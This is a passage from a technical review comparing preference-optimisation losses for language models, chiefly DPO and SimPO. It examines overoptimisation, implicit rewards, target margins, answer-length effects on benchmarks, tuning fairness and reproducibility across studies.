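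They also reversed the sign of the bonus, so that the policy lost reward for spreading out. This kept the smallest model stable at 10⁻⁶ and produced summaries about as good as those from the KL runs. No setting worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Çağatan and Akgün divided only the entropy term, not the KL term, by the answer's length, which makes the two harder to compare. For ordinary text, even their largest entropy coefficient changes the reward by only about half a point, so the entropy runs were close to training with no restraint. They also ran each setting only once.

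SimPO differs from these runs because it trains on fixed pairs, so generating strange text does not lower the policy's training loss. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed pairs and the target margin partly replace the reference model. Their experiments show that an entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the reference model in online training, but not that SimPO would fail if a developer repeatedly collected new pairs from the policy.

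### How the source of the answers changes what is best

Even with fixed judges and prompts, a change in the answers that annotators compare can change which policy is best. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked this out for IPO, the loss with a finite target. If a sampler μ writes the answers, the best policy is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( W_μ(y) / τ )

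where W_μ(y) is the average chance that y beats an answer written by μ, and τ is the weight of the KL penalty.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 95% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C. The table gives W_μ for two samplers.

| Answer | Sampler writes each answer equally often | Sampler writes A 60%, B 30% and C 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.54 |
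| B | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.31 |

If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, the first sampler makes B the most probable, because B gets so much credit for beating C. The second sampler rarely produces C, so A becomes the most probable. Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampler ranks the answer that beats all others first for every set of preferences, although for any given set some sampler does.

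These preferences break the Bradley-Terry model, under which A would have to beat C by more than B does. When preferences follow that model, IPO ranks the answers in the same order whatever the sampler, but the sampler can still change the size of the gaps between them. Under conditions that Chen and colleagues consider common, with a few good answers and many poor ones, a sampler that favours the good answers concentrates the best policy more on the top few answers.

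This effect can build up when a developer trains in rounds, with each policy writing the next round's answers and serving as the next reference model. If preferences have a clear order and each round replaces the reference completely, the policy converges to a single answer. Keeping part of the original reference prevents a complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to giving only one answer. If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can keep cycling among the answers.

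To check these results, Chen and colleagues turned human ratings from the HelpSteer dataset into 4,924 ordered and 118 cyclic sets of preferences, each over four answers. They then applied the formula for the best policy 3,000 times to each set. Stronger dependence on the current policy increased both the collapse and the cycling. They did not train a language model, so the experiment shows where the objective leads but not how fast real training gets there. They reach similar conclusions for DPO, but their formulas do not cover SimPO, which has no reference model.

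### χ²-preference optimisation

A policy can overoptimise on fixed data because the data contain too little information or because the loss uses that information badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the loss is the cause, and propose a small change to DPO called χ²-preference optimisation (χPO).

Their argument depends on how well the reference model's answers cover those of another policy π:

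C(π) = average, over answers written by π, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

C is 1 when the policy and the reference model are the same. For a policy that always gives one answer, C is 10 if the reference model gives that answer a probability of 0.1, and a million if the probability is one in a million. In χPO's guarantee, the number of pairs needed to come within ε of a good policy π* grows in proportion to C(π*) / ε². For DPO, the number depends on the largest C of any policy the model could represent, including absurd ones that no data cover. *SquareχPO* (2025) draws the same contrast and extends χPO to a version with robustness and privacy guarantees.

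χPO replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward. With u = π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), DPO's reward is β log u and χPO's is

β ( u + log u )

The loss also clips very large reward differences. The extra u comes from adding a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the RLHF objective. This divergence depends on the ratio u itself, so it penalizes a large increase in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does.

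Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the learned reward wrongly scores it 1 point above every other answer. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty multiplies that answer's relative weight by e^10, about 22,000, raising its probability to 69%. Under the combined penalty, its probability rises only about ninefold, to 0.09%.

If the reward is right and a rare answer really is better, that answer also stays at 0.09% unless the developer lowers β. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between overoptimisation and bias. They construct an example in which some value of β balances the two well for χPO, but no value does for DPO.

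The guarantee assumes a limit on the implicit reward differences of every policy the model can represent, and it weakens as that limit grows. This condition is hard for a language model to meet. With β = 0.1, a text that has become 10,000 times more probable than under the reference model has an implicit reward of about 1,000, and this does not affect the training loss unless the text is in the dataset.

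The change to the loss also does little to stop probabilities from falling. When an answer's log-probability has dropped by 5, u is only 0.007, and χPO's gradient for that answer is within 1% of DPO's at the same weight. If training makes both answers in a pair less probable, χPO therefore does almost nothing more than DPO to counter the drop directly.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding a supervised loss to DPO does not give the same guarantee for realistic models. This is compatible with the recovery that SimPO showed on GSM8K, since a method can help on one benchmark without being safe in the worst case.

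One experiment compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the χ² results, but they give no settings or scores, so the problem could be the method or their attempt. The mathematical argument against relying on KL alone does not depend on that experiment, but the practical benefit of χPO needs an independent test.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar pairs

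A preference loss also produces a scoring rule, the implicit reward, which some developers use to label new pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how well DPO's implicit reward ranks unfamiliar answers compared with a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

One study compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model, training both on the same preference dataset in each experiment. It used three such datasets and three base models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), with three random seeds. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, roughly a tie. On five other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

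The datasets differed in their prompts, answers and annotators at once, so Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time with Gemma-2B. To test new prompts, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries that the same annotators had labelled. To test new answers, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had Llama-3-8B models write the answers, which GPT-4 then compared. The separate reward model did better in both tests.

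The difference also appeared in the quality of answers. Lin and colleagues trained a Gemma-2B model with DPO for two more rounds on pairs of its own answers. They scored the answers by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Scorer of the new pairs | After first DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

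This is evidence that DPO's ranking ability transfers less well than you would expect from its accuracy on familiar pairs. However, DPO trained for two passes over the data and the reward model for only one, so some of the difference could come from the training settings.

Lin and colleagues did not test SimPO. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's implicit reward was more accurate than DPO's on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but those pairs come from the same source as the training data.

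SimPO's reward may favor answers in the policy's own style over equally good ones, because the policy gives text in its own style a higher average log-probability. If the policy gives its own answer an average of −0.5 and an equally good answer from another model −1.2, SimPO's reward for its own answer is 1.4 higher with β = 2. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which removes much of the effect of style. When one model writes both answers, style matters less, and SimPO's reward could do as well as DPO's or better. A test like Lin and colleagues' would show whether these predictions hold.

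### When the standard of preference changes

None of these experiments isolates a change in what people prefer, and neither do the earlier tests with randomly flipped labels.

A distributionally robust loss prepares for change by minimising the worst loss over a range of distributions near the training data. The robust form of DPO that Kim and colleagues propose, mentioned earlier, is of this type. A simple case shows the effect. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefers A to B, and that among future users the share q could be anywhere from p − ρ to p + ρ. With a reward difference of Δ, the loss is

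−q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ) = log(1 + e^Δ) − qΔ

If Δ is positive, the loss is highest at the smallest possible q, which is p − ρ. The best robust policy therefore has σ(Δ) = p − ρ, as long as this is above one half. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A and ρ is 0.1, the policy should give A only a 60% probability of being preferred.

A target margin has the opposite effect. In the earlier calculation, γ = 1.5 turns a 70% majority into 86% confidence. The next table compares the three policies' average log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability they gave to each user's actual preference. The values are calculated, not experimental.

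| Training | Confidence in A | Loss if 70% of users prefer A | Loss if 50% do | Loss if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| No margin | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.07 | 1.44 |

The margin worsens the result by 0.09 when preferences stay the same and by 0.49 when the majority reverses. All three policies still rank A first, so a benchmark that scores only the answers might show no difference. This effect matters more if a developer uses the implicit reward as a probability or later has to retrain the model on the new preferences.

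This kind of robustness covers only the answers in the dataset. For example, a worst case taken over different opinions of answers A and B gives no information about an unseen answer C.

### Does a target margin cause overfitting under shift?

A larger γ would make the policy move further during training, taking probability away from good answers and giving it to texts that the pairs do not cover. The policy would then do worse on unfamiliar data, while still doing well on data like the training pairs.

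The gradient formula, the tests of γ on Mistral-Base, and the Pythia sweep's results at the higher learning rate give the first step good support.

The second step has only partial support. Probability moved to unseen sequences in the toy experiments with DPO and IPO, but Meng and colleagues did not measure where it went under SimPO.

The evidence for the last step is the weakest. DPO without a target margin lost about as much on GSM8K as SimPO did on three of the five models, although SimPO's losses are consistent with the claim. With SimPO, Mistral-Base lost 6 points at a γ of 1.6, while Llama-3-Base lost 15 at a lower γ of 1.0. The losses follow the learning rate more closely than γ, with 5 to 6 points lost at the two lowest rates and 13 to 18 at the highest. But there are only five models, and the Llama models had both the higher learning rates and the higher starting scores.

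*The Alignment Paradox*, by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one that developed χPO), provides some indirect support. Its factual questions are unlike most preference data, and limiting the learned gap reduced confident errors in long DPO runs. Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training. The finished chat model made 1,630 with its usual chat format and 864 with plain prompts, so changes in the model's parameters, not just the format, account for a large part of the increase. But those changes include supervised fine-tuning. The limit also applied to the gap that DPO learns, not to a target set in advance, and a policy can learn a large gap even with γ = 0.

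A target margin does not harm performance under every shift. AlpacaEval 2 involves a mild shift, and SimPO scored clearly higher there on Mistral-Base with its tuned margin than with γ = 0. Harm from the margin is therefore plausible only with large margins, high learning rates or more distant tasks.

The missing experiment would train one starting model with SimPO at several values of γ, from 0 to about 3, with β fixed, and repeat each value at several learning rates and with several random seeds. It would then test every trained model on held-out pairs and prompts from the same source, and separately on new prompts, answers from other models and pairs relabelled by a different standard. GSM8K and MMLU would measure forgetting. Training the same starting model with ordinary and length-normalised DPO would show how much of any damage occurs without a target margin.

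The comparison should also match models by their scores on familiar data. If a large γ lowers scores on familiar and unfamiliar data alike, the training was simply too strong, and a lower learning rate might fix it. The claim would gain support if two models scored equally well on familiar prompts and the one with the larger γ scored worse on unfamiliar ones.

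## When a comparison of losses carries over to other models and tasks

SimPO's reputation comes largely from the comparison in the paper that introduced it. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO, SimPO and seven other losses, using UltraFeedback prompts in both the Base and Instruct setups. They tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each loss, and always trained for one pass over the data.

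| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO won all eight comparisons, though the 95% intervals for Llama-3-Instruct on Arena-Hard overlap (30.3 to 34.8 for DPO, 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO). SimPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2 are two to four times their standard error. That error is about what sampling 805 instructions would produce, so it doesn't include variation between training runs.

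On other tests, these DPO and SimPO models scored about the same. When GPT-4 rated answers to MT-Bench's 80 questions from 1 to 10, DPO and SimPO had the same average to one decimal place in all four setups. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small size and to rating answers one at a time. On six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the DPO and SimPO averages were within 0.6 points of each other, and DPO was ahead in three of the four setups. SimPO's advantage was in open-ended chat, where GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with another model's.

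### Answer length and the choice of score

The next table compares SimPO's lead over DPO, in points, with the difference in length between their answers. The last row is for the later version of Llama-3-Instruct.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO's length relative to DPO's | Lead, raw win rate | Lead, length-controlled | Arena-Hard: SimPO's length relative to DPO's | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
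| Mistral-Base | +26% | 8.3 | 6.4 | +11% | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +21% | 9.9 | 5.3 | +4% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | +13% | 4.8 | 3.8 | +25% | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −3% | 2.6 | 4.4 | −5% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | −11% | 0.0 | 5.5 | −13% | 1.3 |

For the later Llama model, DPO and SimPO have the same raw win rate, 47.5, but their length-controlled rates are 48.2 and 53.7. SimPO's lead there comes entirely from the correction for its shorter answers. Across the five models, SimPO's raw lead is large where its answers are longer and small where they are shorter, while its length-controlled lead stays between 3.8 and 6.4 points.

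The Arena-Hard scores here are not corrected for length, and SimPO's lead on that benchmark also tends to rise with the relative length of its answers. Five models are too few to show that length caused the lead, and a longer answer to a technical question may be better. But another result in the same paper suggests that length raises Arena-Hard scores. On Mistral-Instruct, contrastive preference optimisation beat SimPO on Arena-Hard by 22.6 to 21.0 with answers about 50% longer, but was 8 points behind SimPO on the length-controlled score.

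Two benchmarks can also rank the same pair of models differently. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-Instruct for their γ-PO experiments, SimPO led DPO 54.3 to 46.8 on AlpacaEval 2, but DPO led 32.7 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard, a difference well within the margin of error.

Even within one benchmark, the scoring rule can change which loss scores higher. Yang and colleagues tested their Llama-3-Instruct models on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Under the strict rule, DPO scored 34.0% and SimPO 33.8%, a difference of one prompt out of 541. Under the looser rule, which allows deviations such as extra formatting or an opening line, SimPO scored 42.8% and DPO 40.7%.

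### Better labels and a stronger starting model

For the later Llama model, Meng and colleagues ranked the generated answers with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM. DPO's length-controlled score rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and SimPO's from 44.7 to 53.7. Better labels therefore added 8 or 9 points, about twice what switching from DPO to SimPO had added with the old labels. (Part of SimPO's rise may come from its new β and γ.)

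Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between losses shrink when the starting model is strong and the data are good. The raw win rates fit this conclusion, as do the Arena-Hard scores, where IPO (36.6), SimPO (36.5) and DPO (35.2) finished close together. But SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled scores grew from 4.4 to 5.5 points.

The results were similarly split on Gemma-2-9B, a stronger model. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 67.8, at least 3 points below all three SimPO runs. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 58.9, while SimPO scored 59.1 at one learning rate and 58.3 at the other two. DPO would therefore have won on Arena-Hard if the comparison had used either of the other two SimPO runs.

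The best Gemma model trained with SimPO was also ranked on Chatbot Arena by user votes. It placed 25th, while the original Gemma model placed 36th. This is the only evidence here from real users. It supports preference training with SimPO on this model, but it can't show whether users would prefer SimPO to DPO, because the ranking had no comparable DPO model.

### How thoroughly each loss was tuned

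Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for each loss, in addition to searching over β and γ. If they ran every combination, they tested 12 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

Trying more settings of a loss can raise its best score by luck. If all settings were equally good and their scores differed only through sampling noise, the best of 48 would beat the best of 12 by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is less than a point on AlpacaEval 2. Luck in the search therefore explains little of SimPO's lead. It matters more whether each search range included the best value for that loss. The lowest β tried for DPO was 0.01, so the search would have missed any better value below that.

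A later comparison searched lower. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses on several models and tasks, using about 651 GPU-days. (The same group had proposed TR-DPO.) They tried values of β for DPO down to 0.001. These settings gave the best results:

| Task and model | DPO: β | DPO: learning rate | SimPO: β | SimPO: learning rate |
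|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chat, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 20 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

For the two larger chat models, DPO's best β was below the range in the SimPO paper. SimPO's best β was outside that paper's range of 2.0 to 2.5 in five of six rows. The best β varied 33-fold for DPO and 40-fold for SimPO. A comparison that copies both losses' settings from an earlier paper may therefore mostly measure which settings happened to suit the new task.

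With the wider search, SimPO led DPO on Arena-Hard by 21.5 to 19.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, though the intervals overlap. In the SimPO paper, its lead for the Base version of Llama 3 8B was 7.5 points. The smaller lead is consistent with the idea that a lower β helped DPO, but the starting models differ. The search also favoured DPO this time, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried three learning rates for DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model but only one learning rate and one γ/β ratio for SimPO.

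Results for the same loss also vary between laboratories. SimPO scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard in Gorbatovski and colleagues' Mistral 7B experiment, the highest of the eight losses. Meng and colleagues had reported 16.6 for SimPO with the same base model, two training datasets, β and learning rate. The 5.7-point difference is nearly as large as the 6.2-point gap between SimPO and DPO in Meng and colleagues' table, so comparing scores from separate papers can't establish which loss is better.

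### ORPO's changing rank

Tuning can reverse the ranking of two losses. ORPO, the reference-free loss with a supervised term, outperformed DPO until Liu and colleagues tuned DPO's β. DPO also had a higher length-controlled score than ORPO in all four of Meng and colleagues' setups, by 0.4 to 11.8 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues then improved ORPO. In its original form, the supervised term lets a developer train a base model in one stage. They moved the supervised training into a separate earlier stage and used only the preference part afterwards. On Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback as the only training data, the scores were:

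| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| ORPO after supervised training, with the supervised term | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| ORPO after supervised training, without that term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| DPO after supervised training | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Removing ORPO's supervised term from the second stage raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 10 points, to about the same level as DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also gave ORPO a scale β like the one in DPO and SimPO. In the larger chat experiment on the same model, tuning β added another 3.5 points and made ORPO the best loss overall.

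The ranking changed each time someone worked on the losing method. In the SimPO paper, ORPO started from the supervised model but kept the supervised term in its loss, so that term probably explains more of SimPO's leads of 7 to 16 points over ORPO than the rest of the loss does.

### One model in three papers

Several papers report results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so comparing their scores helps show how much a score depends on who ran the experiment. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

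| Experiment | Labels | Before training | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, original | PairRM | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Meng and colleagues, later version | ArmoRM | 26.0 | 48.2 | 53.7 | 5.5 |
| Sun and colleagues | ArmoRM | 28.2 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 7.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | ArmoRM | 13.5 | 25.1 | 25.9 | 0.8 |

The change of labelling model explains most of the difference between SimPO's score of 44.7 and its scores of about 54. It can't explain the score of 25.9, because Yang and colleagues used the ArmoRM dataset that SimPO's developers had released.

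Their starting model scored about half as much on AlpacaEval 2 as in the other papers. It is the same public model, so the difference must come from how they generated or scored the answers. Truncated answers are an unlikely cause, since the average length was close to Meng and colleagues' figure (1,972 against 1,920). The starting scores on Arena-Hard were much closer, at 19.2 and 22.3, so the cause is probably specific to AlpacaEval 2. It could be the judge's setup or the random sampling of answers, which Meng and colleagues did not use for Arena-Hard.

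The same improvement in the odds of winning also produces a smaller difference in scores when the scores are low. In the later SimPO experiment, the odds were 1.25 times as high with SimPO, which scored 53.7, as with DPO, which scored 48.2. The same ratio would take Yang and colleagues' DPO score from 25.1 to 29.4, but SimPO reached only 25.9. Much of this shortfall could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of more than a point. By raw win rate, DPO was slightly ahead in their experiment, at 24.6 to 23.5.

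Changing the judge can also change scores. Yang and colleagues' own loss scored 7.4 points higher when GPT-4.1 replaced the original judge, but the answers in the second test were also about 9% shorter, so the judge may not be the only cause. Neither DPO nor SimPO has scores from both judges on the same answers, so it is unclear whether their ranking depends on the judge.

A method's lead over a baseline in the same table is therefore safer evidence than its lead over a score taken from another paper. If a paper copies its DPO baseline from an older one, its new method could look better or worse by 10 points or more for reasons unrelated to the loss function.

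### What mattered more than the choice between DPO and SimPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues divided their eight losses into two groups. The pairwise losses (DPO, SimPO, IPO and ORPO) depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard and the pointwise losses between 13.5 and 17.3. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the study considered all 70 ways of dividing the eight losses into two groups of four. The pairwise-pointwise division gave the largest difference on every chat measure for this model, which would happen by chance once in 70 times. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. On Llama 3.2 3B, the results were mixed and most of the intervals overlapped.

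Their explanation is that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to move both answers' scores away from the level typical of the prompt. This should matter only when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. They tested the idea on small networks that scored artificial data, and the two groups of losses differed most at intermediate network sizes. DPO, SimPO and ORPO reduce to the same loss in that experiment, so it can't be used to rank them.

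If a task is so easy that every loss does well, or so hard that none does, a tie between DPO and SimPO is weak evidence that they are equally good.

The amount of supervised training also affected the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of the UltraChat data before preference training. With 10% of the data, about 21,000 conversations, every loss reached at least 95% of its final score. With 1% to 5%, DPO and IPO did better than the losses without a reference model. At 3%, even ASFT, usually the weakest of the eight losses, scored higher than SimPO.

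This result does not fit well with Meng and colleagues' suggestion that staying close to a weak reference model is not worthwhile. The models with the least supervised training were the weakest references, and DPO still benefited from using them. However, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the settings on a fully trained model and reused them for the others. SimPO may have needed a lower learning rate or a smaller margin when the starting model was weak.

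A comparison limited to DPO and SimPO can also miss a better option. The developers of *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* chose length-normalised DPO.

### Summaries and mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no difference between DPO and SimPO in summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared 500 summaries from each trained Llama 3.2 3B model with the dataset's own. DPO won 91.2% of the comparisons and SimPO 91.6%, a difference of two summaries. The supervised model had won only 35.6%. Seven of the eight losses finished above 90%, so the task was probably too easy to show differences between them.

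SimPO needed a lower learning rate than DPO, 3 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 7 × 10⁻⁷. It also needed a low learning rate in Çağatan and Akgün's Pythia experiment. SimPO looked fragile on their small model, but it performed as well as DPO on a larger model with a suitable learning rate.

The two losses rank differently on mathematics. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models supervised training on worked solutions, then trained them on 52,864 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Programs checked the final answers, so the scores did not depend on a judge's preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the six tests and the average over all six. On the two omitted tests, from the AIME competition, models trained with either loss solved less than 3% of the problems.

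| Test | 7B: DPO | 7B: SimPO | 14B: DPO | 14B: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.0 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| MATH500 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| AMC 2023 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 27.6 | 27.7 |
| Minerva | 19.7 | 19.0 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| Average of six tests | 30.2 | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.5 |

DPO's average was 1.3 points higher at both sizes, several times the standard deviation between random seeds. The seeds seem to cover only the sampling of answers, not repeated training, so this standard deviation too understates the uncertainty. GSM8K accounted for more than half of DPO's lead at 7 billion parameters, but Minerva accounted for about 70% of it at 14 billion. On MATH500 and AMC 2023, the two methods were nearly level at the larger size.

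SimPO's weaker results here are unlikely to be due to too little tuning. The search covered eleven values of β and at least six γ/β ratios for SimPO, compared with six values of β for DPO. But SimPO's best β was 20, the largest value tried, so an even larger one might have done better. The best γ/β ratio was 0.8 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, which at a β of 20 gives a γ of 16 and 1, respectively. A developer who followed the SimPO paper's advice to keep γ between 0.5 and 1.5 would not have tried the smaller model's best setting.

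Neither length normalisation, which weakens the training signal from a single decisive mistake in a long solution, nor the removal of the reference model is enough to explain SimPO's lower scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues' version of ORPO has both features, yet it averaged 29.7 on the smaller model, between SimPO and DPO, and 32.8 on the larger one, level with DPO. The remaining possible explanations are the exact form of SimPO's score, the target margin or the limit on β.

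Both losses raised the smaller model's GSM8K score well above the 66.8 it had after supervised training, whereas training on UltraFeedback had usually lowered GSM8K scores. The choice of preference pairs therefore affected mathematics performance much more than the choice between the two losses.

Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, compared the losses on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model that had already been through instruction training, and adapted SimPO to mathematics by changing the pairs. (This is a different Lin from the one whose group tested DPO's implicit reward.) The aim was to stop training from penalising the correct steps that come before a mistake. MDPO uses three kinds of pairs:

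- A complete correct solution and a complete incorrect one.
- Two continuations of the same partial solution. The method cuts an incorrect solution into steps and has a model finish it several times from each point. If the share of wrong answers rises after a step, that step becomes the start of the rejected continuation, and a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen one.
- A step with an arithmetic error and a corrected version of it. GPT-4 finds the first such error and corrects it.

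In the last two kinds, the earlier steps become part of the prompt. The loss then applies only to the text after them, and SimPO divides by the length of that text, so a mistake has more weight than in a full solution. The formula is otherwise the same as SimPO's, with a β of 0.4.

| Method (Qwen2-7B-Instruct) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 54.6 |
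| SimPO | 82.1 | 54.9 |
| Step-DPO, which applies DPO to single steps | 82.1 | 55.1 |
| MDPO | 83.4 | 56.5 |

SimPO solved 15 more of the 5,000 MATH problems than DPO, a difference well within chance. MDPO solved about 80 more than SimPO, which is better evidence that the new pairs help, although Lin gives no error bars. MDPO also beat Step-DPO, but the two differ in their data as well as their loss, so the result doesn't show that SimPO's reward suits single steps better than DPO's.

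SimPO worked in both mathematical studies with its formula unchanged, but it needed a different β. New pairs improved its results by more than its lead over DPO.

### Where SimPO's lead has held

The most consistent evidence for SimPO comes from chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained on fixed pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts and scored by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues made six such comparisons with DPO, Wu and colleagues made four in their α-DPO paper, Sun and colleagues made two (on Llama-3-Instruct and Mistral-Instruct), and Yang and colleagues made one. SimPO scored higher in all thirteen, by 0.8 to 9.9 points, averaging about 5.

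These leads have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Sampling noise alone would produce roughly 1.5 to 2, so the true lead seems fairly steady within this group. But the thirteen tests are far from independent, because they share prompts, a benchmark and much of a training recipe. The later papers also proposed improvements to preference losses and used DPO and SimPO as baselines. If the shared recipe gives DPO a poor β, repeating it will reproduce SimPO's lead without showing that the lead holds under other recipes.

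Outside these conditions, the ranking of DPO and SimPO is less stable. The two losses tied on summaries, and DPO did better on mathematics with Qwen2.5. On Arena-Hard, SimPO sometimes led only slightly and sometimes trailed. None of the chat comparisons covers a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

### A test of whether a ranking transfers

A direct test would use three starting models from different families and two sets of preference pairs, one for chat and one for mathematics. For each of the six combinations, the experimenter would train with DPO, SimPO, length-normalised DPO, and SimPO with γ = 0. The last two losses would show whether a difference between DPO and SimPO came from length normalisation, the target margin or dropping the reference model.

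The experimenter would try the same number of settings, say twelve, for each loss on every combination. If the best value of β or the learning rate fell at the edge of its range, they would move the range and search again. They would choose the settings using one set of prompts, train five times at those settings with different random seeds, and compute the final scores on a separate set of prompts.

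This comes to 288 runs for the search and 120 for the final models. Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight GPUs, so the whole test would need around 600 GPU-days, slightly less than they used, not counting the judges. Two judges from different developers should score the same chat answers, with and without a length correction, and a program should check the mathematics.

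The experimenter would test transfer by leaving out one combination at a time and using the other five to predict which loss will perform better on it. The spread of the leads matters as much as their average. Suppose SimPO's true lead averaged 3 points and followed a normal distribution across combinations. With a standard deviation of 1 point, DPO would be the better loss in about one new setting out of 700. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would be better in about one out of six, and a developer with a new model or task would have good reason to train with both.
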